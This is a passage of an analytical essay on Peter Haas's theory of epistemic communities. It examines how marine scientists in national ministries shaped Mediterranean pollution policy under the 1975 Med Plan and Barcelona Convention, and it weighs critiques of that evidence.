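# Epistemic communities in national bureaucracies and the policy ideas they carry

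## What is an epistemic community, and why do government posts matter to it?

An epistemic community is a network of experts who agree on what causes a problem in their field and on what governments should do about it. Scholars of international relations use the idea to explain how scientists, economists and other specialists shape what states want and how states pursue it. The political scientist Peter Haas gave the idea its standard form in *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992).

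Haas argued that leaders turn to specialists when a problem is too technical for them to judge where their country's interests lie, and that the specialists' description of the problem strongly influences what the leaders then regard as the national interest. Many theories of international relations assume instead that a state knows its interests and how best to pursue them. That assumption is reasonable for a border dispute, but much less so for a technical problem. A head of government who hears that a common industrial chemical may be thinning the ozone layer cannot work out alone whether a ban would leave the country better or worse off, so diplomats have no settled interest to defend. Haas still thought that international power and domestic pressure limit what states can do, but that they leave a good deal of latitude, within which the choice of adviser matters.

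### The four elements

Haas defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals who are acknowledged experts in their field and can speak with authority on the parts of it that matter for policy. Its members have four things in common. Haas suggested Keynesian economists (followers of John Maynard Keynes) as a possible example.

Members of an epistemic community share *principled beliefs*, the values that give them a reason to act. Keynesians, for example, see mass unemployment as a harm that governments have a duty to prevent. Members also share *causal beliefs* about what produces the problem and which policies would change it. Keynesians believe that slumps come from too little total spending, and that a government can make up the shortfall by spending more or taxing less. Members share *tests of validity*, their own standards for what counts as knowledge. Keynesians check claims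 against national income statistics and the models built on them, and don't accept moral arguments for thrift as evidence. Finally, members share a *policy enterprise*, the set of practical problems to which they apply their expertise in the belief that people will benefit. For Keynesians, these problems are budgets, interest rates and the rules of international money.

The definition is not limited to natural scientists, though much later research has treated it as if it were. Members can come from several disciplines and need not hold formal meetings. They may all live in one country, although Haas expected a community that crossed borders to have stronger and longer-lasting influence. The communities he had in mind were small.

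### Where the term came from

Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, credits the sociologist Burkart Holzner with the first use of the term "epistemic community", in 1968. She traces the idea to Ludwik Fleck's "thought collective" of 1935, a group with a common style of thinking. Holzner and his co-author John Marx later applied the term to people who share a faith in the scientific method. Haas thought this definition too loose, since two scientists can both trust the method and still interpret the same ambiguous data in opposite ways.

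In 1975 John Ruggie, a scholar of international organisation, borrowed Michel Foucault's term *episteme*, meaning a dominant way of looking at social reality, and described epistemic communities as sets of roles that grow up around an episteme. Ruggie thought that either a shared bureaucratic position or shared training could produce such a community. Haas narrowed the term to a specific group of people whom a researcher could in principle list by name. He also changed the order of events, so that experts normally hold their beliefs before they take office and bring them into the job.

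Ernst Haas, Peter's father and Ruggie's teacher, wanted a community's beliefs to pass tests that outsiders would also accept, because he hoped to show that collective decisions grow more rational over time. Peter Haas was more sceptical and settled for the community's own tests. An epistemic community in his sense can therefore be wrong. He studied the political influence of expert advice rather than its correctness, so a community's success in changing policy is no evidence that its science was sound.

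### Telling it apart from other groups

Many groups bring knowledge to government, and Haas drew two grids to distinguish them. One sorts groups by their principled beliefs and causal beliefs. The other sorts them by their common interests and by whether their knowledge is agreed on, disputed or absent. The table below combines the two grids.

| Group | Principled beliefs | Causal beliefs | Knowledge base | Common interests |
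|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic communities | Shared | Shared | Consensual | Shared |
| Interest groups and social movements | Shared | Unshared | Disputed or absent | Shared |
| Disciplines and professions | Unshared | Shared | Consensual | Unshared |
| Bureaucratic coalitions | Unshared | Unshared | Disputed or absent | Shared |
| Legislators and bureaucratic agencies | Unshared | Unshared | Disputed or absent | Unshared |

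Economists as a whole are a profession. They share techniques and a body of knowledge, but have no common view of what the economy is for. Keynesians may be an epistemic community because they also share values and a programme. The same may be true of the various schools of development economics.

Unlike members of an epistemic community, members of an interest group can share goals without agreeing on how the world works. In Haas's example of international whaling management, the managers of whaling firms formed an economic interest group, environmentalists formed a lobbying coalition, and cetologists (whale biologists) were the epistemic community. He also proposed a behavioural test. If new evidence undermined their causal beliefs, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, while an interest group would carry on. This is a demanding standard for people with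 careers and reputations at stake, but an observer can at least check whether they meet it.

An epistemic community in office can look just like an ordinary bureaucracy. Haas followed the usual view that agencies act largely to protect their missions and budgets. Members of an epistemic community may work in the same offices and use the same leverage, but he expected their shared beliefs to govern how they use it.

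Real groups are hard to sort into these categories. In the special issue of *International Organization* that Haas's essay introduced, John Ikenberry examined the British and American economists who helped design the monetary settlement after the Second World War. Cross counts them as an influential epistemic community, but Haas put them among the groups that only resembled one. Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, found 638 works that cite Haas's essay and reported that few of them identify a community by its four elements. Most use the term for any group of experts who give policy advice.

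### From uncertainty to interpretation

Haas's causal argument starts with uncertainty. By this he meant that decision makers lack either adequate information about the situation or the general knowledge needed to predict the results of different choices. Demand for expertise is greatest where a policy works only if other states adopt matching ones, and where an action has many consequences that nobody can fully estimate.

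Leaders do not always notice when they don't understand a problem. Haas thought it often takes a crisis or a shock to make them stop relying on habit. After a shock, leaders struggle to tell who their allies will be or which strategy will keep them in power, and their ministries' standard procedures may stop working. With little guidance from political calculation or routine, they are more open to new advice. Experts sometimes cause the shock themselves, as when a scientific finding reaches the newspapers and alarms the public and officials at the same time.

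It is less clear why leaders then listen, and Haas gave two accounts without choosing between them. Organisation theorists expect leaders to defer to anyone who can offer credible technical advice. Students of politics expect them to defer only to advice that serves ends they already had, or that helps them build a coalition (a leader can also blame the experts if the policy goes wrong). The second account, taken alone, would leave experts with little influence of their own. Haas replied that leaders may be uncertain even about their own political interests, and that experts whom a government calls in for political reasons may still move policy towards goals it had not considered. This shows that experts can matter in such cases, though the case studies must show how often they do.

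At this stage, the experts provide interpretation. In a slump, a Keynesian adviser reports the unemployment figures, but also tells the minister that weak demand caused the slump, that cutting the budget will deepen it, and that the country will recover faster if its trading partners expand as well. Each statement rules out some of the minister's options, and the last one redefines the national interest to include what other countries do. The minister still chooses, but Herbert Simon argued in his work on the limits of rationality that people facing complex decisions compare only a few options. Haas concluded that whoever selects those options has a large share of the power.

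### Why a post adds something to advice

Haas had two reasons to look beyond experts' ability to persuade ministers. Earlier research on scientific advisers had found that they had, at most, small and temporary effects on American policy and regulation. Governments with the same scientific evidence had also reacted differently, as the United States and Britain did over the cancer risk from the pesticides aldrin and dieldrin, and agreement among experts alone could not explain the difference.

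In his view, whether expert knowledge reaches policy depends on the experts' ability to "gain and exercise bureaucratic power". A community that "consolidates bureaucratic power within national administrations" and international secretariats stands to make its influence permanent and spread its views into wider international politics. In Dunlop's restatement, experts have to both persuade decision makers and obtain positions in government.

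A government post here means any position in a ministry, an agency or an official delegation from which an expert can advise, draft, negotiate or decide. Many of these posts are obscure. Haas advised researchers to look for names that recur on the delegation lists for intergovernmental meetings, and for the people who write the background reports and brief the diplomats. The number of such posts grew quickly in the decades before he wrote. Around 1950 there were 70 independent countries with 850 ministries, about 12 each. By 1975 there were 140 countries with 2,500 ministries, nearly 18 each. The US federal government employed 123,927 scientific and technical staff in 1954 and 238,041 in 1983. This growth created openings for experts in general but did not put any particular community in charge.

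Experts in office can change policy by persuading the officials who decide, or by bureaucratic preemption, in which the experts' own office takes over the decision. This can happen when a minister delegates the decision to them, or when they draft a rule that nobody else in the government is competent to contest. Keynesian officials might persuade a finance minister to believe in managing demand, for example, but they can also preempt the decision by preparing a budget that a minister with no opinion on the matter signs.

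A minister whom experts have persuaded may keep the new belief, and the policy with it, after they leave. Preemption is likely to last only as long as the experts keep the office and the office keeps its authority. Preemption also depends on the office's powers. Experts in a regulatory body can preempt because the body makes and enforces rules itself. A coordinative body can only encourage other parts of government to act, so it gives experts little beyond a platform for persuasion. Dunlop describes a situation close to preemption, in which officials have come to trust an established group so completely that they adopt its ideas out of habit. She thinks this is most plausible in technical fields where the political stakes are low or hidden. Critics of rule by experts object to this kind of arrangement on democratic grounds.

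According to an old saying about bureaucracies, where officials stand depends on where they sit. If a post reshapes the expert who takes it, then the post alone explains the policy, which is a problem for Haas's argument that epistemic communities matter. Haas answered that professionals bring their training and convictions with them, and that ties to colleagues elsewhere give them moral support and make it harder to recant. He cited surveys in which civil servants in the major Western democracies saw themselves mainly as technicians, policymakers and brokers, while elected politicians saw themselves as advocates and partisans. But he conceded that a common faith in science does not protect scientists from political temptation or from pressure by the institutions that employ them.

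In the last step of the sequence, the community helps to create lasting institutions. Adler and Haas (1992), in *Epistemic Communities, World Order, and the Creation of a Reflective Research Program*, argue that its influence persists mainly through them. Once a group is in place, Haas expected it to stay until a later crisis cast doubt on its ability to advise. The sequence can also run in a loop. *Do Regimes Matter?*, his earlier article on Mediterranean pollution, describes how an international regime (the principles, norms, rules and procedures that states share on one issue) first gave a group of experts more power at home, and how the experts then turned their governments towards new objectives.

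### What the theory predicts

If Haas is right, policy should move toward a community's causal beliefs in the countries where its members hold government posts, and should move later, or less, where they hold none. He asked for such comparisons, both between governments with and without an active community and between the years before, during and after its activity.

A community should also lose influence when its members no longer agree, because their agreement gave their advice its authority. By Haas's own test, they ought to stop offering advice at that point. If members lose their posts or their access, policy should drift back unless the community has already convinced the people who decide or left binding rules in place. Expert influence should lead to cooperation between states only where the experts' causal beliefs call for it. For international commodity agreements, the new consensus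 was that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and the attempt to coordinate policy collapsed. Where experts do help establish cooperation, Haas expected that it could survive a shift in the balance of power among the states that first supported it.

Dunlop considers international coordination too strict a standard for success. She thinks the famous cases are extreme and that experts usually affect policy indirectly, through what decision makers learn from them. This is a fair correction, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a researcher can nearly always find that some decision maker learned something from experts.

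Governments also choose their experts, which creates a more serious problem for testing the theory. Dunlop distinguishes communities that formed on their own in the research world from those that officials assembled to justify or carry out a decision they had already made. Her examples include the Delors Committee, which worked out how to achieve a European monetary union that political leaders already wanted. In a case like that, experts hold posts and policy changes, as Haas would predict, but the experts got their posts because of the policy goal. A case therefore supports the theory only if the experts held their views before they took office and the government had not already settled on the policy when it appointed them. Haas recommended reconstructing members' beliefs from their early publications, legislative testimony and speeches, then tracing their activities and identifying the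 credible alternatives that their influence shut out.

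## How did scientists in Mediterranean ministries change national policy?

Haas developed his argument by studying the Mediterranean, where governments that distrusted one another agreed in the 1970s to protect their shared sea. He published the case first in *Do regimes matter?* (1989) and then in the book *Saving the Mediterranean* (1990). Balsiger, Cugusi and VanDeveer note in *Still Saving the Mediterranean* that both the book and the idea are still widely used.

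He wanted to know why governments keep to an international regime when nobody can force them to. His answer was that the regime had strengthened experts, who then redirected their governments. To test this, he carried out more than ninety interviews, read UN archives and compared eighteen Mediterranean coastal states. The states took part in the same regime and dealt with the same UN officials, but ecologists and marine scientists had gained far more influence in some administrations than in others.

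### The Med Plan

In the late 1960s oil slicks and balls of tar became more common on Mediterranean beaches, while cities and factories discharged growing amounts of untreated waste. Stjepan Keckes, the first coordinator of the later Mediterranean Action Plan, recalls in *Les 30 ans du Plan d'action pour la Méditerranée*, a special issue of the UN magazine Notre Planète, that some people expected the sea to die within a few decades. The underwater explorer Jacques Cousteau widely publicized such warnings. France, Italy and Malta did the early work on joint action with help from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), which governments created after the 1972 Stockholm conference on the environment, then took over coordinating the work and made the Mediterranean its first large programme.

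Sixteen coastal states adopted the Mediterranean Action Plan in Barcelona on 4 February 1975, as Borzoni (2024) recounts in *The Mediterranean Protection Between Environment and Politics*. The plan had chapters on assessing the state of the sea, on managing the environment, and on supporting measures. A second conference in Barcelona adopted a binding treaty, the Barcelona Convention, on 16 February 1976, and it came into force two years later. Two protocols accompanied it, one on dumping from ships and aircraft and the other on cooperation in oil spills and similar emergencies. Haas called the plan, the Convention and its protocols the Med Plan. UNEP describes it as the model for its later programmes in other seas, of which Haas counted ten by 1989.

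The early protocols required fairly little of governments at home. A ban on dumping mainly affects shipowners, and every state gains from help with an oil spill. In 1980 governments signed a further protocol on pollution from land, which covered each country's own factories, sewers and farms. These are costly to clean up, and their owners have political influence. Governments around the North-East Atlantic and the Baltic had signed similar agreements in 1974, but most of them were rich and had working administrations. The 1980 protocol is therefore the better test of whether Mediterranean governments had changed their minds.

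### Why cooperation looked unlikely

Several of these governments had recently been at war. Egypt and Israel fought in October 1973, and Turkey's invasion of Cyprus in July 1974 brought it close to war with Greece. Algerian and Moroccan troops clashed in Western Sahara in January 1976, days before the conference that adopted the Convention. Keckes considered persuading every state to take part, whatever its quarrels, one of the main difficulties. Another was a dispute over whether the plan should also cover the Black Sea, which would have brought in the Soviet Union.

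The states also differed greatly in wealth. Governments on the southern and eastern shores suspected that a common environmental policy would hold back their industries. At the time, developing countries were demanding a New International Economic Order, with better terms of trade and more control over their own resources. Haas judged that many of their policymakers objected far more to negotiating with an exploitative North than to a polluted sea.

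Even research was sensitive. *Facteurs de progrès en coopération internationale pour l'environnement* (Le Prestre, Brown and colleagues, 1991) draws several examples from Haas's book. African states worried that foreign scientists working near their coasts would weaken their claims to the continental shelf. Some suspected that a UNESCO oceanography programme was a cover for the United States and the Soviet Union to map the seabed and find hiding places for submarines. Among the richer states, France was reluctant to supply figures on its radioactive discharges, and Italy, France and Spain prevented impartial studies of where their pollutants went and what harm they did.

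In one respect, though, the conditions suited Haas's theory well, because officials did not know which pollutants their countries were emitting, how much of them the sea contained, what they did to human health or how to control them. In *Environment*, a later survey of pollution treaties, Haas adds that this ignorance left politicians unable to tell which industries would resist, so they took political risks they would probably have avoided otherwise. They turned to scientists for advice, although the tourist industry objected to any public admission that the sea was unsafe.

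### How UNEP built an alliance of scientists

The epistemic community in this case consisted of ecologists and like-minded marine scientists, some at UNEP and others in national laboratories. They thought of the sea as a system in which currents, rivers, living things and human activity on the coast affected one another. They therefore believed that controlling one pollutant at a time would achieve little, and that governments should regulate all the main sources and plan the development of their coasts. They would still allow some discharges, because they thought the sea could absorb some waste and that research could establish how much.

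UNEP wrote this outlook into the treaty's definition of pollution. The Convention defines pollution as putting substances or energy into the sea, directly or indirectly, with harmful results for marine life, human health, fishing, water quality or enjoyment of the coast. This covers oil from tankers, city sewage, pesticides carried by rivers from farmland and hot water from power stations. Other disciplines used narrower definitions. The broad one suited the ecologists' science and was also useful in diplomacy, because it included each government's worst pollution problem.

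UNEP officials knew that currents could not carry pollutants across the Mediterranean. But they wanted an agreement that covered the whole sea, so they appeared to agree when others described its pollution as a common problem. This mistaken belief made agreement possible and strengthened the position of the North African states, which could present themselves as affected by European waste. Technical experts also merged the national figures on pollution from land so that no country would stand out as the worst offender. In both cases, people with expert knowledge helped bring about the agreement by withholding what they knew, which fits poorly with the idea that an epistemic community owes its influence to the advice it gives. Systematic surveys later found the sea in better condition than people had feared in the early 1970s, but by then the negotiations were well under way.

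Money helped hold the alliance together. According to EBSCO's encyclopedia entry *Mediterranean Nations Sign Antipollution Pact*, UNEP allotted more than $7 million to the plan in 1975, while the Mediterranean states together were due to pay only $375,000. Laboratories around the sea did much of the scientific work through MED POL, a monitoring programme that began in 1976. UNEP gave laboratories research funds and equipment for measuring pollutants, and trained their technicians. It chose whom to fund partly to strengthen its allies, and many laboratories came to depend on it financially. It also spread the plan's regional centres around the basin to reward countries that took part.

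UNEP invited scientists to its meetings as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. Because they didn't have to defend a national position, they could compare results and reach a common view before any government had taken one. An Egyptian and an Israeli chemist could discuss mercury in fish without waiting for their governments to settle their political differences. The participants went home with data, foreign contacts and a reputation as their country's specialist on the subject.

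Equipping laboratories in poorer Mediterranean countries also helped persuade their governments. Developing countries distrusted French data but generally accepted the same information from UNEP, which they considered impartial. They trusted their own scientists most of all. Algeria and Egypt came to support the additional protocols only after producing their own measurements. To gain this trust, UNEP accepted delays and some data of lower quality than the best European laboratories would have supplied. This was a sensible way to persuade governments, since they seldom act on figures they suspect a rival has arranged.

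### From the laboratory to the ministry

The alliance still needed members inside national governments, and suitable posts opened at about the same time. Governments had to name a body to report on their national environment for the Stockholm conference, and many later set up environment ministries or agencies. These offices needed staff who understood pollution. In most of the countries, the only recognised experts were the scientists already working with UNEP, so the ministries hired them.

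This order of events reduces some of the doubt about cause and effect. Ministers picked these scientists because few other qualified people were available, not because of their ecological beliefs, which in many cases the ministers would not have known. The scientists brought a more ambitious agenda into government than the one for which the ministers had created the offices.

Most of the new offices were only coordinative bodies, which had to rely on persuasion. If a fertiliser plant kills fish in a nearby bay, officials in a coordinative body can measure the phosphates, write a report and ask the ministry of industry to act. But that ministry exists to increase production and may well ignore the request, and the officials have to try to persuade it again for each new factory. Officials in a regulatory body can set a limit on the plant's discharges and enforce it. Seven of the environment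 bodies that Haas studied became regulatory, and their staff could then use bureaucratic preemption as well as persuasion.

The regime strengthened officials in both kinds of office. Environment officials met like-minded colleagues from other countries at the meetings where states drafted new protocols, and together they pressed for stricter rules covering more sources of pollution. Once a government had signed, its officials could point to a treaty obligation when the ministry of industry or finance resisted them. Meeting the obligation required monitoring, laboratories and staff, which enlarged the environment office. Haas described the result as an effective transnational coalition, and it explains how a regime with few means of enforcement could grow stronger over time.

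The land-based protocol shows what this coalition could achieve. Industrialised and developing states disagreed over whether to adopt emission or ambient standards. Emission standards limit what a factory discharges, wherever it is, while ambient standards limit the concentration of a pollutant in the surrounding water, so a factory on a clean coast may discharge more than an identical one on a polluted coast. In 1977 the developing states feared that the protocol would delay their industrial growth. The compromise applied emission standards to the most dangerous substances and ambient standards to the rest. Because the northern coast was much more polluted than the southern one, this placed the heavier burden on the industrialised countries.

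Haas treats the protocol as an example of a treaty that follows scientific agreement about how much waste an ecosystem can take. Across-the-board cuts, such as the 50 per cent reductions that the North Sea states later adopted, aren't based on such an estimate, and ministers chose those percentages for their political appeal. The Mediterranean rules match what the ecologists believed, but they also gave industries in the poorer states a cost advantage, and those states would have welcomed the rules for that reason alone. The protocol therefore shows that the scientists' approach could win acceptance, but not how much their arguments contributed.

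Haas described what the governments had learned using a distinction from the organisational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön. In single-loop learning, an organisation finds better means to its existing ends, as when a port authority that wants clear shipping lanes finds a cheaper way to remove oil. In double-loop learning, it also adopts new ends, as when the authority decides that the harbour should support fish. Haas thought the experts in office brought about double-loop learning and led governments to treat the health of the sea as an objective in itself.

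### How the countries differed

The comparison between countries carries most of the weight in Haas's argument. The table gives his account of nine of the eighteen.

| Country | Position of the experts | Policy towards the Med Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Algeria | Gained influence as the country built up its own research | Opposed it at first, then reversed its position after 1975 |
| Egypt | Entered a new environment agency and committees in 1980–82 | Came to favour further protocols once it had its own data |
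| Greece | Environment officials took charge of the negotiations | Supported it, with the foreign ministry standing aside |
| Israel | Environment officials took charge of the negotiations | Supported it, with the foreign ministry standing aside |
| France | Strong ministry at home, but weaker than the foreign ministry abroad | Controlled pollution at home, but bargained to protect its interests abroad |
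| Italy | Many scientists, but no full environment ministry until 1986 | Gave its scientists little direct control over policy |
| Libya, Morocco, Tunisia | Environment offices that existed largely in name | Gave it weaker support |

Greece and Israel are the clearest cases of bureaucratic preemption. Foreign ministries normally weigh a treaty against everything else they want from the other parties, and both countries had serious disputes with their neighbours. Yet their foreign ministries handed the Med Plan negotiations to environment officials, who cared mainly about the sea. The diplomats may have thought the subject too technical and minor to fight over. That would still support Haas's argument, since experts can take over a decision most easily when nobody more powerful wants to make it.

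France's environment ministry generally got its way on pollution at home, but the foreign ministry prevailed over it in international negotiations. France paid 48 per cent of the budget for the Blue Plan, the part of the Mediterranean programme that studied the region's future development, but blocked money for research that might have weakened its bargaining position. Experts who hold authority over domestic policy can therefore lack it in international talks, and counting the posts they hold would not reveal this difference.

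Italy's case helps to separate the effect of scientists' expertise from the effect of their position in government. Italy had more marine scientists than most of its neighbours, yet it was not among the leaders in changing policy. Haas attributed the scientists' limited influence to their lack of a full ministry until 1986. But Italy was also one of the largest polluters, and its industries would have been costly to clean up, so its government would have been cautious whatever its scientists said.

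A similar doubt applies to Libya, Morocco and Tunisia. A nominal environment office gives experts little means of changing policy, as Haas argued, but a government with little interest in pollution is also likely to create only a nominal office. The comparison would be stronger if it included a government that cared about pollution but had no experts in office, or an indifferent one that appointed them anyway.

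Algeria changed its policy most sharply. In the early 1970s it was among the states most hostile to environmental cooperation with Europe. After 1975 it produced its own pollution data, came to support the Med Plan and accepted controls that it had earlier seen as a threat to development. Haas credited the country's marine scientists with the change.

The Algerian scientists, however, wanted to control pollution but did not hold all the beliefs about the sea as a single system that united the rest of the community. By Haas's own definition, they were at best partial members. Their success is good evidence that a government will change its policy when its own specialists measure a problem and get officials to listen, but weaker evidence that those specialists must belong to an epistemic community. Le Prestre and colleagues similarly found a hint of circularity in Haas's argument, because he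 did not say clearly enough how to tell whether a country had such a community.

Egypt's agency and committees date from 1980–82, several years after the Med Plan began and after the Convention was signed. Experts in the agency could help carry out and extend the agreement, but they could not have caused Egypt to join. The same must be true wherever experts took office late. Haas's mechanism therefore explains why policy grew stricter after 1975 better than it explains why states came to Barcelona. The early agreement owed more to UNEP, public alarm and a vague belief in a common problem.

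He also thought that such communities had the most influence in developing countries, where fewer people could challenge their expertise. Unlike a French industry ministry, which had its own engineers, a ministry in a poorer country often had nobody who could dispute a pollution estimate. This helps explain why Algeria and Egypt, which had far fewer scientists than Italy, moved further from their original positions.

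### Haas's case against other explanations

Many scholars of international relations would have looked first for a dominant state that created a regime to suit itself and pressed weaker states to comply. France was the obvious candidate, with its large economy, advanced marine science and old colonial ties to North Africa. If French pressure explained Algeria's shift toward cooperation, Algeria should have become more cooperative as it became more dependent on France.

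The trade figures in *Do regimes matter?* weigh against the view that France coerced Algeria into supporting the Med Plan. Over the period Haas examined, France's share of Algerian imports fell from 32 to 23 per cent, and its share of Algerian exports from 22 to 13.4 per cent. Algeria therefore moved towards the plan while France was losing economic leverage. The relationship was still very unequal, since Algeria accounted for less than 1 per cent of French trade, so France may still have had some means of pressure. But a theory of coercion has to explain why pressure would have worked better as French leverage declined, and why the rules put the greater burden on industrialised states, including France.

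Haas concluded that the public had not driven the change in Mediterranean policy. Political scientists had linked environmental policy in rich countries to changing values and the growth of green movements, and he looked for signs of these in the French press and in surveys of Athenians. Israel had only four small environmental groups, yet its environment officials took over the negotiations. In Haas's later survey, public concern in Europe was still very modest until the late 1980s, well after governments had signed the land-based protocol. Alarm about a dying sea helped put the subject on the agenda in the early 1970s, but it cannot easily explain why policy then differed so much between countries.

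Visible damage may also have pushed governments to act. In Algeria, zinc killed shellfish at Ghazaouet in 1975, and waste from pulp and paper production killed fish at Mostaganem in 1976. Fertiliser and petrochemical plants caused further fish kills at Annaba, Arzew and Skikda, and people on the coast became alarmed. Haas nevertheless denied that sudden, visible changes in the environment explained the shifts in policy. In the early 1970s, a UN consultant had already described Algeria's harbours as "evil smelling places", with gas and oil bubbling up in some of them, and the government had not acted. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, because the fish kills of 1975 and 1976 came just as Algeria began to change its position and would have made its scientists' warnings much easier to believe.

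The most serious alternative explanation is rational self-interest. Robert Keohane and other theorists had argued that states can cooperate without a dominant power if they expect to deal with one another repeatedly. An international organisation helps by supplying information and exposing cheats. On this view, the Mediterranean states already wanted a cleaner sea for good economic reasons, since income from tourism grew every year in the 1970s and early 1980s, and UNEP merely made it easier for them to get one.

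Haas objected that such a theory takes the states' interests as given, while in this case the interests themselves changed. Algeria, for example, stopped treating pollution control as a threat to its development. Governments also could not have calculated the gains from cooperation when they did not know what they were discharging. The sea's currents count against the theory too, because if pollutants did not cross the basin, a well-informed government could have cleaned up its own beaches and ignored the opposite shore. The ecologists' broad programme is easier to explain by their beliefs than by what each state stood to gain from its neighbours.

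Self-interest better explains why poorer states agreed to take part at all. UNEP offered them equipment, training and research money at little cost, and the later rules were lenient on their industries. Even a government that cared nothing for the sea could have accepted those terms. But the offer does not explain why some of these governments later created regulators with power over their own factories. The influence of experts in office better explains that step.

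## How well does the Mediterranean evidence hold up?

Haas's explanation depends on experts having taken posts before policy changed. But a government that has already decided to take pollution seriously is likely to create an environment ministry, hire scientists to run it and pass stricter laws. In that case, the earlier decision led to both the appointments and the laws.

### Did the posts come before the change of mind?

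Research on why governments create environment ministries partly supports this objection. In *The Global Spread of Environmental Ministries*, Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) found that between 1960 and 2009, countries had strong incentives to set up a ministry if they were becoming democracies while environmental problems were prominent internationally. Greece fits this description. Its military government fell in July 1974, about half a year before the coastal states adopted the Med Plan, and the new government may have had its own reasons to build up an environment office and support the plan. This is awkward for Haas, because Greece is one of his two clearest cases of bureaucratic preemption. The pattern does not explain Algeria and Egypt, which were not becoming democracies in those years.

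The sociologists Frank, Hironaka and Schofer propose a broader cause. They argue that the world came to regard environmental protection as a basic duty of any state, and that governments created ministries, national parks and environmental laws to match. This partly supports Haas's account, because a government that opens a ministry to meet that expectation may not yet have settled views on pollution, leaving the experts it hires room to shape them. But the same expectation could have led governments to adopt stricter rules without help from their scientists.

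Algeria's reversal is Haas's best evidence that scientists influenced governments. It came only after the country's own scientists had begun to measure the pollution, and UNEP's equipment meant that scientists in the poorer countries could gain standing before their governments took any interest in their work. This makes it less likely that the Algerian government had changed its mind first. However, the case is better evidence that scientists gain influence from data than from official posts, because Haas attributes the Algerians' rise mainly to the growth of national research.

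Italy's delay is more direct evidence on whether government posts matter. The Italian government had joined in the earliest work on common action, so it had some concern for the state of the sea, and the country had many marine scientists. If concern and expertise were enough, Italy should have acted early even without a full environment ministry. The cost to its industry could also explain the delay. One test is whether policy changed faster once the ministry existed, from 1986, but Haas's 1990 book came too soon to judge, and by then Italy was also carrying out European Community law.

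His other observations, including the nominal offices in Libya, Morocco and Tunisia and the agency Egypt set up late, fit both explanations. So do the Greek and Israeli cases, because environment officials there may have won their authority over the negotiations or received it from a government that already sympathised with them.

Haas called the Mediterranean a "most expected case", meaning that conditions favoured the experts so strongly that the theory should hold there if it holds anywhere. Officials knew very little about the problem, most of the countries had few rival specialists, and a UN agency was paying for the research. If experts had made no difference there, that would have seriously undermined the theory, but their success is weaker evidence in its favour. It suggests that experts in office can redirect a government, but not that they usually do, and it is a poor guide to fields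 where ministers already know what they want or where industry has its own scientists.

### What counts as success?

Haas judged the Med Plan mainly by what governments did, counting new laws, new ministries and investment in pollution control. The ministries shouldn't count as evidence that governments changed, because he also uses them to explain the change. He had much less evidence about the water. The share of unsafe beaches fell from about 33 per cent to about 20 per cent in ten years, which is a real gain for bathers but little guide to the metals and pesticides in the sea as a whole.

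The political scientist Gabriela Kütting, in *Distinguishing Between Institutional and Environmental Effectiveness in International Environmental Agreements* (2000), argues that scholars such as Haas had measured the wrong thing. An agreement is institutionally effective if its members cooperate and change their behaviour, and environmentally effective if it prevents or removes the damage that led states to negotiate. Researchers who look only for institutional effectiveness compare the situation with what went before, so almost any change counts as progress. Kütting would compare it with what is needed to protect the sea. She accepts that a working institution is necessary, but on her reading the Med Plan was less successful environmentally than politically.

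Kütting's best evidence is in the treaty texts. The first two protocols covered dumping and emergencies, but not the oil that tankers routinely discharge during loading and unloading. This was a large omission, because oil was the main worry of the 1970s. Marpol, a global shipping treaty, did forbid such discharges in the Mediterranean, but Kütting lists eight coastal states that had not joined it, including Algeria, Libya and Turkey. Costa's *Environmental Cooperation in the Mediterranean* later put operational discharges of oil from ships at 250,000 tonnes a year.

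The 1980 protocol on pollution from land had a different weakness. It listed the substances that governments should eliminate or limit, but set no emission limits or deadlines and left the parties to adopt common standards gradually. In the Genoa Declaration of 1985, governments promised sewage treatment for every city of more than 100,000 people within ten years, but Kütting notes that they never wrote these targets into the treaty. According to Costa, only 69 per cent of the roughly 600 coastal cities with more than 10,000 inhabitants had a treatment plant, and many of the plants were in poor condition.

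Haas had an answer to this kind of criticism. In *Institutions for the Earth* (1993), he and his co-editors, Robert Keohane and Marc Levy, judged institutions by their political effects. That is reasonable for a theory about what governments do, and it means that Kütting's argument weakens the claim that cooperation saved the Mediterranean more than the claim that experts changed policy. But it weakens the second claim too, because the ecologists wanted governments to control every main source of pollution, and a count of new laws will overstate their influence if the laws contained no limits or deadlines.

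Kütting's conclusion also goes further than her evidence. She says the land-based protocol brought no environmental benefit, but she infers this from its wording, not from measurements of the sea. Governments could have cleaned up more than the text required. The population of the Mediterranean countries also grew from 246 million in 1960 to 450 million in 1997, so keeping the sea in the same condition might still count as an achievement.

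People who worked on the plan disagreed about the standard too. For her doctoral thesis, *Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, Frantzi (2007) asked 25 people connected with the plan to rank statements about effectiveness, then used statistics to group those who ranked them alike. One group, mostly the plan's own staff, partner organisations and research centres, thought bringing the countries together was success enough. Another, which included all the independent researchers, wanted to see compliance with the law and a cleaner environment. The sample is small, but it is unsurprising that people who ran the plan preferred the standard it had already met.

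### Did scientists keep their influence?

Haas expected an epistemic community's influence to last once institutions embodied its ideas. Frantzi and Lovett (2008), in *Is science the driving force in the operation of environmental regimes?*, tested whether science still drove the Med Plan about thirty years after it began. They used three methods and focused on MED POL, the monitoring programme through which UNEP had built its alliance of scientists.

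Frantzi and Lovett first examined the statistics in MED POL's public database for 1975 to 1993. It held about 10,000 samples of marine life tested for metals and other trace elements, and about 4,000 tested for chlorinated chemicals such as DDT. Laboratories had spread these samples over hundreds of monitoring stations and dozens of species, which absorb pollutants at different rates. About nine stations in ten had fewer than 25 observations for the whole period. The best series for mercury, from a station near Haifa, had 98 measurements of one fish species over six years and showed no clear trend. The best series for PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, had 16 measurements over three years. Frantzi and Lovett concluded that nobody could tell from these data whether the Mediterranean had become cleaner. Haas's optimism and Kütting's pessimism about the water therefore both remain unproven.

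They then read the plan's policy documents, which Frantzi had collected over about six months at its secretariat. Only eleven countries, including Algeria, Greece and Israel, signed monitoring agreements between 1999 and 2004. Egypt, France and Italy did not. Several governments ran their own monitoring programmes and did not report the results to MED POL. Only four countries supplied figures on what their cities and factories discharged.

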